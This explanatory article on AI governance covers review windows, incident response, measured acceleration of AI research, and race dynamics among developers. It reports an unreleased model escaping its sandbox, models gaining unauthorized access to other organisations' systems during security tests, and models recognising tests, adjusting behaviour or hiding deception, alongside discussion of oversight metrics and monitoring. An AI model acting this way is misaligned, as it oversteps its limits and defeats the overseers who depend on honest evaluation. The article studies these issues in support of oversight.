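# Time for Human Review and Incident Response During Fast AI Development Races

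## What counts as time for review and response

Human review of an AI model means testing it, judging what it might do, and deciding whether anyone may use it. Incident response means noticing that a model already in use is doing harm, and stopping it. The time available for both depends on how quickly new models arrive and how quickly they act. The subject is part of AI governance, the study of how companies, governments and outside bodies steer AI development. It mostly concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, because people have the least experience of what these can do. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

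### The life of a frontier model

A developer first pretrains a frontier model, adjusting it on a vast amount of text until it predicts text well. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. During training, engineers save copies of the model called checkpoints (some companies write "snapshots"), which testers can run much as they would run the finished model. In April 2026, Anthropic described testing several checkpoints, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes about a model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists checkpoints among the evidence for a company's own auditors.

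The first chance to stop a model's development comes during training. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" capability threshold, regardless of release plans. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported a pause in the company's frontier training efforts in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated computer environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cites early evidence that a coming model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

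The decision to stop can come later for some dangers. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a Frontier Model Forum report on its member companies' practices, notes that misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide access to the model, so developers can test for it close to release. Other abilities need testing earlier. A model that acts on its own may do something unexpected even in a controlled setting, a deceptive model may undermine the tests themselves, and a thief may steal a model that would be valuable to a sophisticated adversary. Early testing is difficult, though, because benchmarks may reveal little about a model before post-training.

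The company first uses inexpensive automated benchmarks to compare a candidate for release with an older model it already judged safe. If the new model looks markedly stronger, experts test whether it removes a particular obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this testing takes a few days to a couple of weeks. The results go to what software engineers call a release gate. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) treats the gate as configuration that specifies which benchmarks to run, which thresholds to enforce, and which rollout policy to follow. Whoever sets the thresholds therefore partly decides in advance when a release will be blocked. People with authority decide the rest. At OpenAI, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects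 the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Companies often use a model internally before releasing it to the public. During this internal deployment, the model is frequently an agent that writes code and runs commands on company machines. The company can also say no to a model at this stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that the company's tests had missed.

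A developer can approve a limited release and refuse a general one, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Updates follow, including further post-training, new tools and new connections to other software. The last chance to say no comes after release, when the developer or a government can end access to the model. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to those two models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, gives up this last chance because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

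### Three kinds of time

The review window is the time between a testable version of a model becoming available and the decision to use or release it. One model can have several review windows. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic held the first deployable version back from its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. Research leaders then reviewed the findings, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. The company later wrote that the most worrying behaviour was missed during this window and emerged only in monitored use, partly because 24 hours "encouraged focus on the most blatant failures". Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. It kept adjusting the training during internal use, so the review window for the partner release opened later, once the version that partners received existed.

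Response time runs from a model's first harmful action, whether or not anyone has noticed it, to the moment someone or something stops it. It has four parts: detection, attribution (working out which model or agent did it, and under whose account), decision and containment. Containment can take seconds. OpenAI has a mechanism that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Detection can take months. In July 2026, after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The scan missed some transcripts, and the company did not find a fourth incident, from January, until August, a seven-month delay that faster containment would not have shortened.

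Laws and institutions adapt on a third, slower timescale, institutional time. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the rules for companies that supply such models, was due in May 2025. The European Commission published it on 10 July, after a drafting process with nearly 1,000 participants (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The rules took effect that August, but the Commission's power to enforce them, including by recalling models, began only on 2 August 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes this delay as a grace period. During that year, Anthropic alone released Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.

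Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that responses of this kind already take years and may not speed up when AI progress does. Governments acting in haste could also adopt restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. The paper also suggests that responses might speed up, because rapid progress could concentrate political attention and AI forecasting tools could help institutions adapt. This seems possible, though the European dates show that attention alone does not shorten a grace period.

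### When a response comes in time

Time to serious harm is the time from the first harmful action to damage that nobody can undo. A response succeeds if

detection + attribution + decision + containment < time to serious harm.

Suppose a company's coding agent starts copying customer records to a public website and would take 6 hours (360 minutes) to publish the sensitive part (all numbers here are invented). A monitor flags odd traffic after 40 minutes. Engineers then need 60 minutes to trace it to one agent among hundreds, a manager needs 30 to approve a shutdown, and the shutdown takes 10. Detection and response take 140 minutes in total, which leaves the company 220 minutes to spare.

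If the agent works four times as fast and the staff work at the same speed as before, serious harm arrives after 90 minutes, and the same 140-minute response is 50 minutes too late. Attribution is the only one of the four parts whose removal alone would bring the total under the limit, to 80 minutes. Instant detection would still leave 100 minutes, and instant containment would leave 130. A company that has bought a very fast off switch may therefore have improved the part that mattered least.

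In practice, response time isn't always a simple sum of steps. Staff can shut down every agent first and trace the one responsible afterwards, which removes attribution from the inequality but also halts a lot of harmless work. They can also decide in advance when to halt. The safeguards that 日本時事新聞 described include an automatic halt if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, so the halt doesn't have to wait for a manager. A bigger weakness of the inequality is that time to serious harm can only be estimated beforehand. Response times also vary with holidays and night shifts, so a company whose average response just meets the condition will often fail it.

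The condition also limits the common practice of releasing a model early and relying on the ability to withdraw it. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that easily modified deployments let a company gather evidence while it can still intervene, but says this mainly helps with risks that grow continuously. When severe harm comes suddenly, the time to serious harm is close to zero and no response is quick enough, so the developer can rely only on the review window.

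### Calendar time and capability time

All the durations so far are in calendar time, but one can also measure a period by how much AI capability advances during it. A review of 20 business days takes 28 calendar days, which is about 8% of a year's progress at today's pace. If progress runs four times as fast, those 28 days contain 112 days of progress at today's pace, or about 31% of a year's worth. To keep the share at 8%, reviewers would have to finish in 7 calendar days, or 5 business days.

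Calendar time is still the right measure of whether testers had long enough to do their work, because a frozen checkpoint does not grow more dangerous while they examine it and a four-week laboratory study still takes four weeks. Capability time matters for how long the results stay valid and how much new ability each review has to cover. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model may lack a dangerous skill with today's tools but show it with tools released later. Chan and colleagues note that if progress accelerates, a decision to develop the next model could mean a much larger jump in capability than it does now, so the same four weeks of testing would have to cover more new ability.

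Some safety policies already measure time by gains in capability. Anthropic describes its threshold for AI-driven research as "compressing two years of progress into one". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies partly on whether they schedule evaluations by growth in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or by fixed periods. It gives one framework 0% because that framework specifies neither.

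Capability time is hard to measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives the model a score of 161.98 on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 159.46, which falls inside that interval. An index that cannot clearly distinguish two successive models is unlikely to show how much capabilities changed during a four-week review. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its research, but added that its indicators lag and would have difficulty detecting a very recent acceleration. People may therefore not learn that capability time has sped up until after several reviews on the old schedule.

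Competition adds another quantity, a company's lead, which is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. In 2026 Logan Graham, who heads the team at Anthropic that tests models by attacking them, expected other developers to ship systems comparable to Mythos Preview in six to 18 months, according to Claw Times, citing a CNBC report. A 28-day review would use up between 5% and 15% of that lead. Because the forecast depends on the follower's speed, the lead can shrink even if the leader doesn't slow down. If the follower starts progressing twice as fast, it will close the same gap in half the time.

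### Cases that strain the definitions

When a model changes every week, it is not obvious which version to test or when to review it. The EU Code sets a cycle, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises as lighter evaluations at trigger points, a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, monitoring afterwards, and another full assessment before the developer updates its report on the model. OpenAI reconsiders such reports for its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The sensible reading is that a new review window opens whenever a change is large enough to alter the earlier decision. But ten updates that each add 3% to a dangerous ability add 34% together, even if none seems large enough to review. Comparing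 each version with the last one that had a full review, instead of with last week's, would catch this cumulative change. A fixed six-month interval also helps, but if development were four times faster than today, it would contain two years' worth of progress at the current rate.

Slow harms can also leave too little time to respond. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers who hand their work to AI could lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors. No single harmful action starts this loss, and no alarm marks the point at which too few people remain who could teach the skill again. That point may be years away, but each part of the response also takes longer. Someone has to measure the loss to detect it, the decision to act may need agreement across a whole company or industry, and containment means retraining people. Nobody has a reason to hurry in the early stages, which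 can delay the response further.

The last case is a long review that cannot change the decision. A company might give testers 40 days with a model after signing its launch contracts and committing to go ahead whatever they find. The review window closes when the company decides, so in this case it is zero days long. The tests may still help guide monitoring or the next update. A legal deadline can have the same effect on a regulator. Under the EU Code, as Gilbert + Tobin explain, developers of the riskiest models may hand over their safety framework as late as two weeks after the model goes on the market, and a regulator who first reads it then has no review window before release. By this measure, Anthropic's 24 hours counted for more than the 40 days in the example, because research leaders could still have kept the model out of the company's systems at the end of them.

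## How faster AI research shortens the time available

AI models now do part of the work of building their successors. The case that this leaves people too little time for review has three premises:

1. AI makes AI research faster.
2. The people and institutions that review new models do not speed up as much.
3. Progress in safety is harder to measure than progress in capability, so AI speeds it up less.

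If all three are true, each review has to cover more new capability than the one before, using tests and safeguards that have fallen behind. This can happen without full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds a more capable successor with little or no human help. If research ran twice as fast with people still in charge, test results would go out of date in half the time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argued that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed this possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

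### How much faster research has become

The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

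The public evidence is the growth of AECI, Anthropic's combined benchmark index. Neighboring models such as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 can be too close to tell apart, but a trend across a year of models is less affected by that noise. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests this may be lower because the earlier figures for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

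AI progress can speed up without AI being the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90% acceleration to April 2024. That acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so a new way of training can also nearly double the pace. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, so the doubling at Anthropic seems to come on top of that earlier jump. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the new acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI help.

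Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

But Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's estimate of 1.9, which METR reported as a doubling. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

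The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling that AI plausibly caused. The company has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

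Measurements that take less effort are harder to interpret. In a METR survey published in May 2026, participants said that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. A controlled trial should avoid this problem by randomly assigning which tasks people may do with AI. But when METR ran one with software developers, some considered the risk of having to work without AI when choosing which tasks to submit. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will understate the gain.

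Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

The inference depends on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of researchers' other work. Suppose coding and other work matter equally, and output is the square root of one multiplied by the square root of the other (economists call this a Cobb–Douglas model). Eight times the code, with other work unchanged, then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. A reader commenting on Kwa's note works through the case where other work is a strict bottleneck. Researchers who used to spend half their time on other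 work could then at most double their useful code. An eightfold rise would mean either that the bottleneck is not strict or that much of the new code adds little. Another commenter describes a team that tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often, which supports the second possibility.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own research. It also found that humans remain involved even where some parts of the work are becoming automated. AI can speed up one step, such as writing code, without shortening the whole process, because other steps hold it up.

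On 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the company had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this self-improvement runs without people.

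Both statements can be true. Four variants of one model family can appear in quick succession without the frontier moving any faster, and AI can contribute a lot to progress that is no faster than before. The October report deserves more weight than an interview because it is a measurement. The first premise therefore has good support at one company, for tasks with clear answers, but much weaker support across the industry.

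### The limits set by computing power and experiments

Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a new training method works. An experiment can occupy scarce chips for days or weeks, and a researcher who thinks faster still has to wait for the result. The literature on a software-driven intelligence explosion is about whether progress could keep accelerating despite this limit, with AI improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips.

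Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that progress accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency. If it yields one and a half doublings, the improved software supplies the next doubling of effort in less time than the last one took, so progress speeds up. If it yields only 0.7 of a doubling, progress slows even when AI does all the research, because good ideas become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them.

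That condition leaves out the wait for experiments. How much the wait matters depends on whether more thinking can replace more computing, for instance through smaller or better-chosen experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on four AI companies. Labor and computing power were substitutes in one version of their model but complements in another, which accounted for the need to run experiments at the scale of the largest current models. In that second version, a shortage of chips soon limited what extra labor could add.

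Cotra uses the same ideas in reverse, to work out how much AI must be speeding up researchers if overall progress has doubled. The calculation has three steps:

- Capability grows through better software and through more training compute. If software used to supply between half and two-thirds of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3, because METR's figures are uncertain.
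- Better software comes from labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments has not accelerated, labor has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labor speed-up has to keep growing merely to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts it at perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which appears to support the estimate of 10. However, METR has criticized the company's staff surveys as weak evidence, partly because of their sample size and the framing of the questions. The estimate of 10 is also hard to reconcile with *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. A rise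 from 1.6 to 10 in roughly half a year would be extraordinary. Either the newer models made an enormous difference, the earlier figure was too low, or something other than researchers' labor explains more of the doubling than METR thinks. Few people outside the companies expected a doubling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

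METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take this finding on trust too. METR also reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

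### Whether reviewers and institutions keep up

METR's work illustrates the second premise. Its assessment took eleven weeks. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made about five months' worth of progress in that time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this 113 days after 15 July, which is late for an early warning, even though METR had far better access than outside evaluators usually get.

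Legislatures are slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the US Congress can take several years to act, and he expects AI to change completely in that time. He thinks even policymakers' recent steps are at least a year behind the technology. He also grants that governments often have good reason to be slow, since they hold grave powers that they should not use in haste. This matters for any plan to speed up institutions, because part of the delay comes from hearings, consultation and appeals, which exist to catch mistakes.

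AI can help reviewers as well as researchers. Agents can read logs around the clock, and a regulator can drop steps that technology has made unnecessary. Amodei gives the example of drug approval, which typically takes seven to eight years in the United States or Europe. AI simulation may soon replace some of the slow experiments involved, and Amodei wants agencies to develop standards now for accepting such methods, so that they can adopt them as soon as they work.

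The objection holds for steps that consist of reading, sorting and calculating, but it is weaker where the delay comes from waiting for something to happen. The most worrying behavior of Mythos Preview appeared in monitored use after the 24-hour review, and faster analysis doesn't shorten the wait for such behavior to appear. An accountable person also has to understand the findings before deciding on them, and AI can reduce the time this person spends reading more easily than the time they spend thinking.

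### What a fixed review does to a faster cycle

If review keeps its length while everything else gets faster, simple arithmetic shows how quickly it becomes the main delay. Let *r* be review's share of the original development cycle and *k* the factor by which all the other work speeds up. The whole cycle then speeds up by

1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. If review takes *r* = 20% of the old cycle and the other work becomes *k* = 10 times as fast, the new cycle takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 times as long as the old one. It runs about 3.6 times as fast, and review takes up 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%, of it. If review stays the same length, the cycle can never run more than five times as fast, however fast the other work becomes.

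The table applies the formula to an invented cycle of 100 days.

| Case | Review (days) | Other work (days) | Whole cycle (days) | Speed-up | Review's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 80 | 100 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Other work runs twice as fast | 20 | 40 | 60 | 1.7 | 33% |
| Half the other work waits for experiments, the rest runs ten times as fast | 20 | 44 | 64 | 1.6 | 31% |
| All other work runs ten times as fast | 20 | 8 | 28 | 3.6 | 71% |
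| As above, with review cut in half | 10 | 8 | 18 | 5.6 | 56% |

The third case shows why the dispute over experiments matters. If experiments keep their present length, review takes up less than a third of the cycle even when everything else becomes ten times faster. The doubling measured at Anthropic suggests a situation closer to the second case than to the fourth, although METR measured growth in capability, not the length of each step.

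Cutting ten days of review saves 10% of the cycle at the starting point and 36% in the fourth case. No other change in the fourth case could save as much, since all the remaining work takes only eight days, so a manager who wants to save time will look at review first. During a review, expensive computers may stand idle, customers go without a better product, and a faulty model stays in use even if the new one fixes the fault. The company also runs about 13 cycles a year instead of fewer than four, so its reviewers spend 261 days a year on reviews instead of 73. After a dozen reviews that found nothing serious, the next one will look like a formality. These pressures to shorten review would exist even in a company without competitors, and competition adds to them.

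The arithmetic so far assumes that developers wait for each review to finish, so reviews become more frequent but each still covers 80 days' worth of development at the old pace. In practice, developers start on the next model while people are still testing the last one. Working this way, the hypothetical company originally sends a model to review every 80 days. After the tenfold speed-up, it could send one every eight days, but a single review team that spends 20 days on each model can take only one every 20 days. In those 20 days, developers now do what used to take 200 days, so each review has to cover two and a half times as much new capability as before.

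The company could hire more teams to keep up with the number of models. But each review would then begin before the last had ended, so each team would have less time to learn from the previous team's findings.

### The gap between oversight needed and oversight achieved

Chan and colleagues describe the same problem without assuming that review has a fixed length. They use "oversight" to mean that people understand the research process and exercise informed control over it, for instance by checking AI-written work for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. A gap can remain even when a company has enough staff and tools, because the company can decide that using them takes too much time or money.

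Automation can narrow or widen the gap. It can free researchers from routine coding and leave them more hours for checking. Agents produce extensive logs, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. More capable models may also make fewer mistakes. But automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions per day, each of which may need checking, and their results may be harder for people to follow. Chan and colleagues also point out that researchers could spend the freed hours on capabilities instead of checking, which would speed up progress and increase the need for oversight.

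Their March 2026 paper proposes 14 metrics for following these changes. The ones in the table bear most directly on review.

| Metric | What the company would record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | Hours that researchers spend on each activity, including oversight | Time-tracking software raises privacy concerns |
| Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects, by level of oversight | Someone has to tag and follow the work over time |
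| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of attempts by AI to undermine real research | The company has to define an incident and be able to detect it |
| Red-team experiments | Share of deliberate sabotage by a test model that oversight catches | A model following instructions may behave unlike one acting unprompted |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | How AI contributes to decisions such as starting a training run or deploying a model | The company has to identify which decisions count |
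| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take, and the human approval each one needs | Permissions differ between teams and need regular updates |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. More AI involvement in major decisions would be tolerable if defects were falling and alarming if they were rising. Data on how staff spend their time would also test the bottleneck argument. If a company's output of AI-written code rises eightfold and the hours its staff spend on checking rise by a tenth, either the tools have become far better or people are checking much less of each change. Companies could use the retrospectives to find out which, but these take the most effort of the oversight measures recommended to them. When the paper was written, there was little data even on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

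### Whether AI can speed up safety work as well

The third premise is that safety is harder to measure than capability. Researchers can check whether a model writes better code by running the code and counting the successes. But when they observe a model deceiving people less often, it may have become honest or may have learned to hide its deception. Chan and colleagues give this as the reason why safety may be harder to accelerate than capability. They add that frontier models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior, so a good score on a safety test is weaker evidence than a good score on a coding test.

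One counterargument is that AI will speed up safety work too. Chan and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Faster research could produce automated tools that oversee AI more effectively or more cheaply than people can. AI might also learn to forecast biological or chemical attacks before it can help much with making the weapons, in which case faster research would strengthen defense more than attack.

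Agents should be most useful against failures that people have already described and can score, because agents can try one method after another and score each one. Before release, reviewers also have to find failures that nobody has described yet, such as those that Anthropic's assessments of Mythos Preview missed.

Someone also has to decide which research is worth doing. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. Those predictions could be checked against the benchmark results, but benchmarks often can't show whether a proposal for making models more honest works, because a model that merely hides its deception better would also score well.

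There is little data to settle the question. When Chan and colleagues wrote, it was unclear whether AI raised the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams, and most tests of AI on research tasks covered software engineering. They recommend that companies use staff surveys and task-based tests to compare AI's effect on safety research with its effect on capabilities research. Without such comparisons, the third premise rests more on a plausible argument than on measurement.

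AI could also produce safety proposals much faster than people can judge them. If agents write ten times as many proposals and experts have no more hours to review them, each proposal gets a tenth of the attention, so safety research has the same review bottleneck. Automated researchers would help most with limited review time by building faster and more reliable tests, since a test that takes one day instead of five shortens the 20 days in the first table. People would still need to confirm that the new test catches what the old one caught.

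Whether safety work keeps pace also depends on how much of the new research capacity a company gives it. A safety team whose members each work ten times as fast can still fall behind if most of the computing power goes to the people building the next model. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

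## Why competing developers cut review time

Competition gives a company another reason to shorten its reviews, because each week of testing is time in which a competitor could release first. A company can shorten its reviews for this reason even if it believes longer reviews would be better for everyone, including itself.

### A two-company example

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a new model ready for testing, and both want a contract worth $100 million. Each chooses between a four-week review and a one-week review. If they choose the same length, each has a 50% chance of winning the contract. If only one chooses the shorter review, its three-week head start raises its chance to 80%. Each shortened review also adds a risk of a serious accident that would scare customers away from both companies, and this risk costs each company an average of $20 million. The table gives expected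 profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B reviews for four weeks | B reviews for one week |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews for four weeks | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| A reviews for one week | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

If B takes four weeks, A makes 60 by cutting its review and 50 by keeping it. If B takes one week, A makes 10 by cutting and nothing by keeping. So A cuts whatever it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 10 when both could have had 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It applies only under certain conditions:

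- There is a prize for being first. If a head start raised the chance of winning only to 65%, cutting would bring in $15 million and cost $20 million, and neither company would cut.
- The harm falls on others too. Each cut costs the two companies $40 million together, but the one that cuts pays only half. If it had to pay the whole amount, it would keep the long review.
- The companies cannot make an enforceable agreement. A contract that fined either of them more than $10 million for a short review would keep both at four weeks.

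Real companies compete again with each new model, which can make caution worthwhile. Suppose A keeps its long reviews for as long as B does, and cuts them for good once B cuts. B then gains $10 million once by cutting and loses $40 million in every later round, so it should hold back if it sees more than a 20% chance of another round. This works only if A can see how long B's reviews take and there is a next round. A company that expects the winner of this round to stay ahead permanently has little reason to consider the next one.

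### The original race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out what happens with any number of competitors and with precautions that can vary by degrees. Their model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams racing to build the first transformative AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When it is low, skimping on safety gains a team a lot of ground.
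- *s* is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that trims its precautions by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. On the other side, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

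*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at full precaution if that figure is above 1. This is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

With *μ* = 2 and maximum enmity, two teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. Five teams take 40% of full precautions, which gives a 60% risk. Halving the enmity between the five lowers the risk to 20%. Mergers, joint projects and trust between teams therefore all reduce the risk in the model.

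Knowledge of capabilities increases the risk. For two hostile teams with *μ* = 2, the risk rises from zero to 33% if each team knows its own capability, and to 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a close follower feels pressure to match it. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of precaution equals its lead divided by the enmity, so halving the lead halves the precautions.

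There are exceptions. When enmity and *μ* are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. When teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

Frontier companies publish benchmark scores, so their situation is closest to the case in which everyone knows everything. They shouldn't necessarily hide their progress, though, because secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need, as Armstrong and colleagues point out. The percentages depend on mathematical forms chosen for convenience, so only the directions of the results are worth applying to real companies.

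### How much the prize matters

The commercial prize for winning and the harm all companies would share in a catastrophe both push them to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these effects. In its model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and serving customers takes the rest. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

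The main numbers come from an AI Futures Project scenario in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan compares this race with a common rule that gives all the labs the same research share, set at the level that maximizes their combined value.

| Scenario | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 | 75% |
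| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| Two labs race | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 15 | 81% |

Removing the contest for the prize lowers the probability by 63 percentage points, and the common rule lowers it by 69. The contest therefore accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and coordination.

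Delay gives safety research time to catch up, which lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together). Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers that sum by 0.0025. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 0.083, which is 33 times as large. Of this, 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience for profit, 0.005 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.075 from delay hurting the lab's chance of the prize. If an extra month of review lowered the hazard by 0.03, the labs would want it as a group, but each would refuse it alone.

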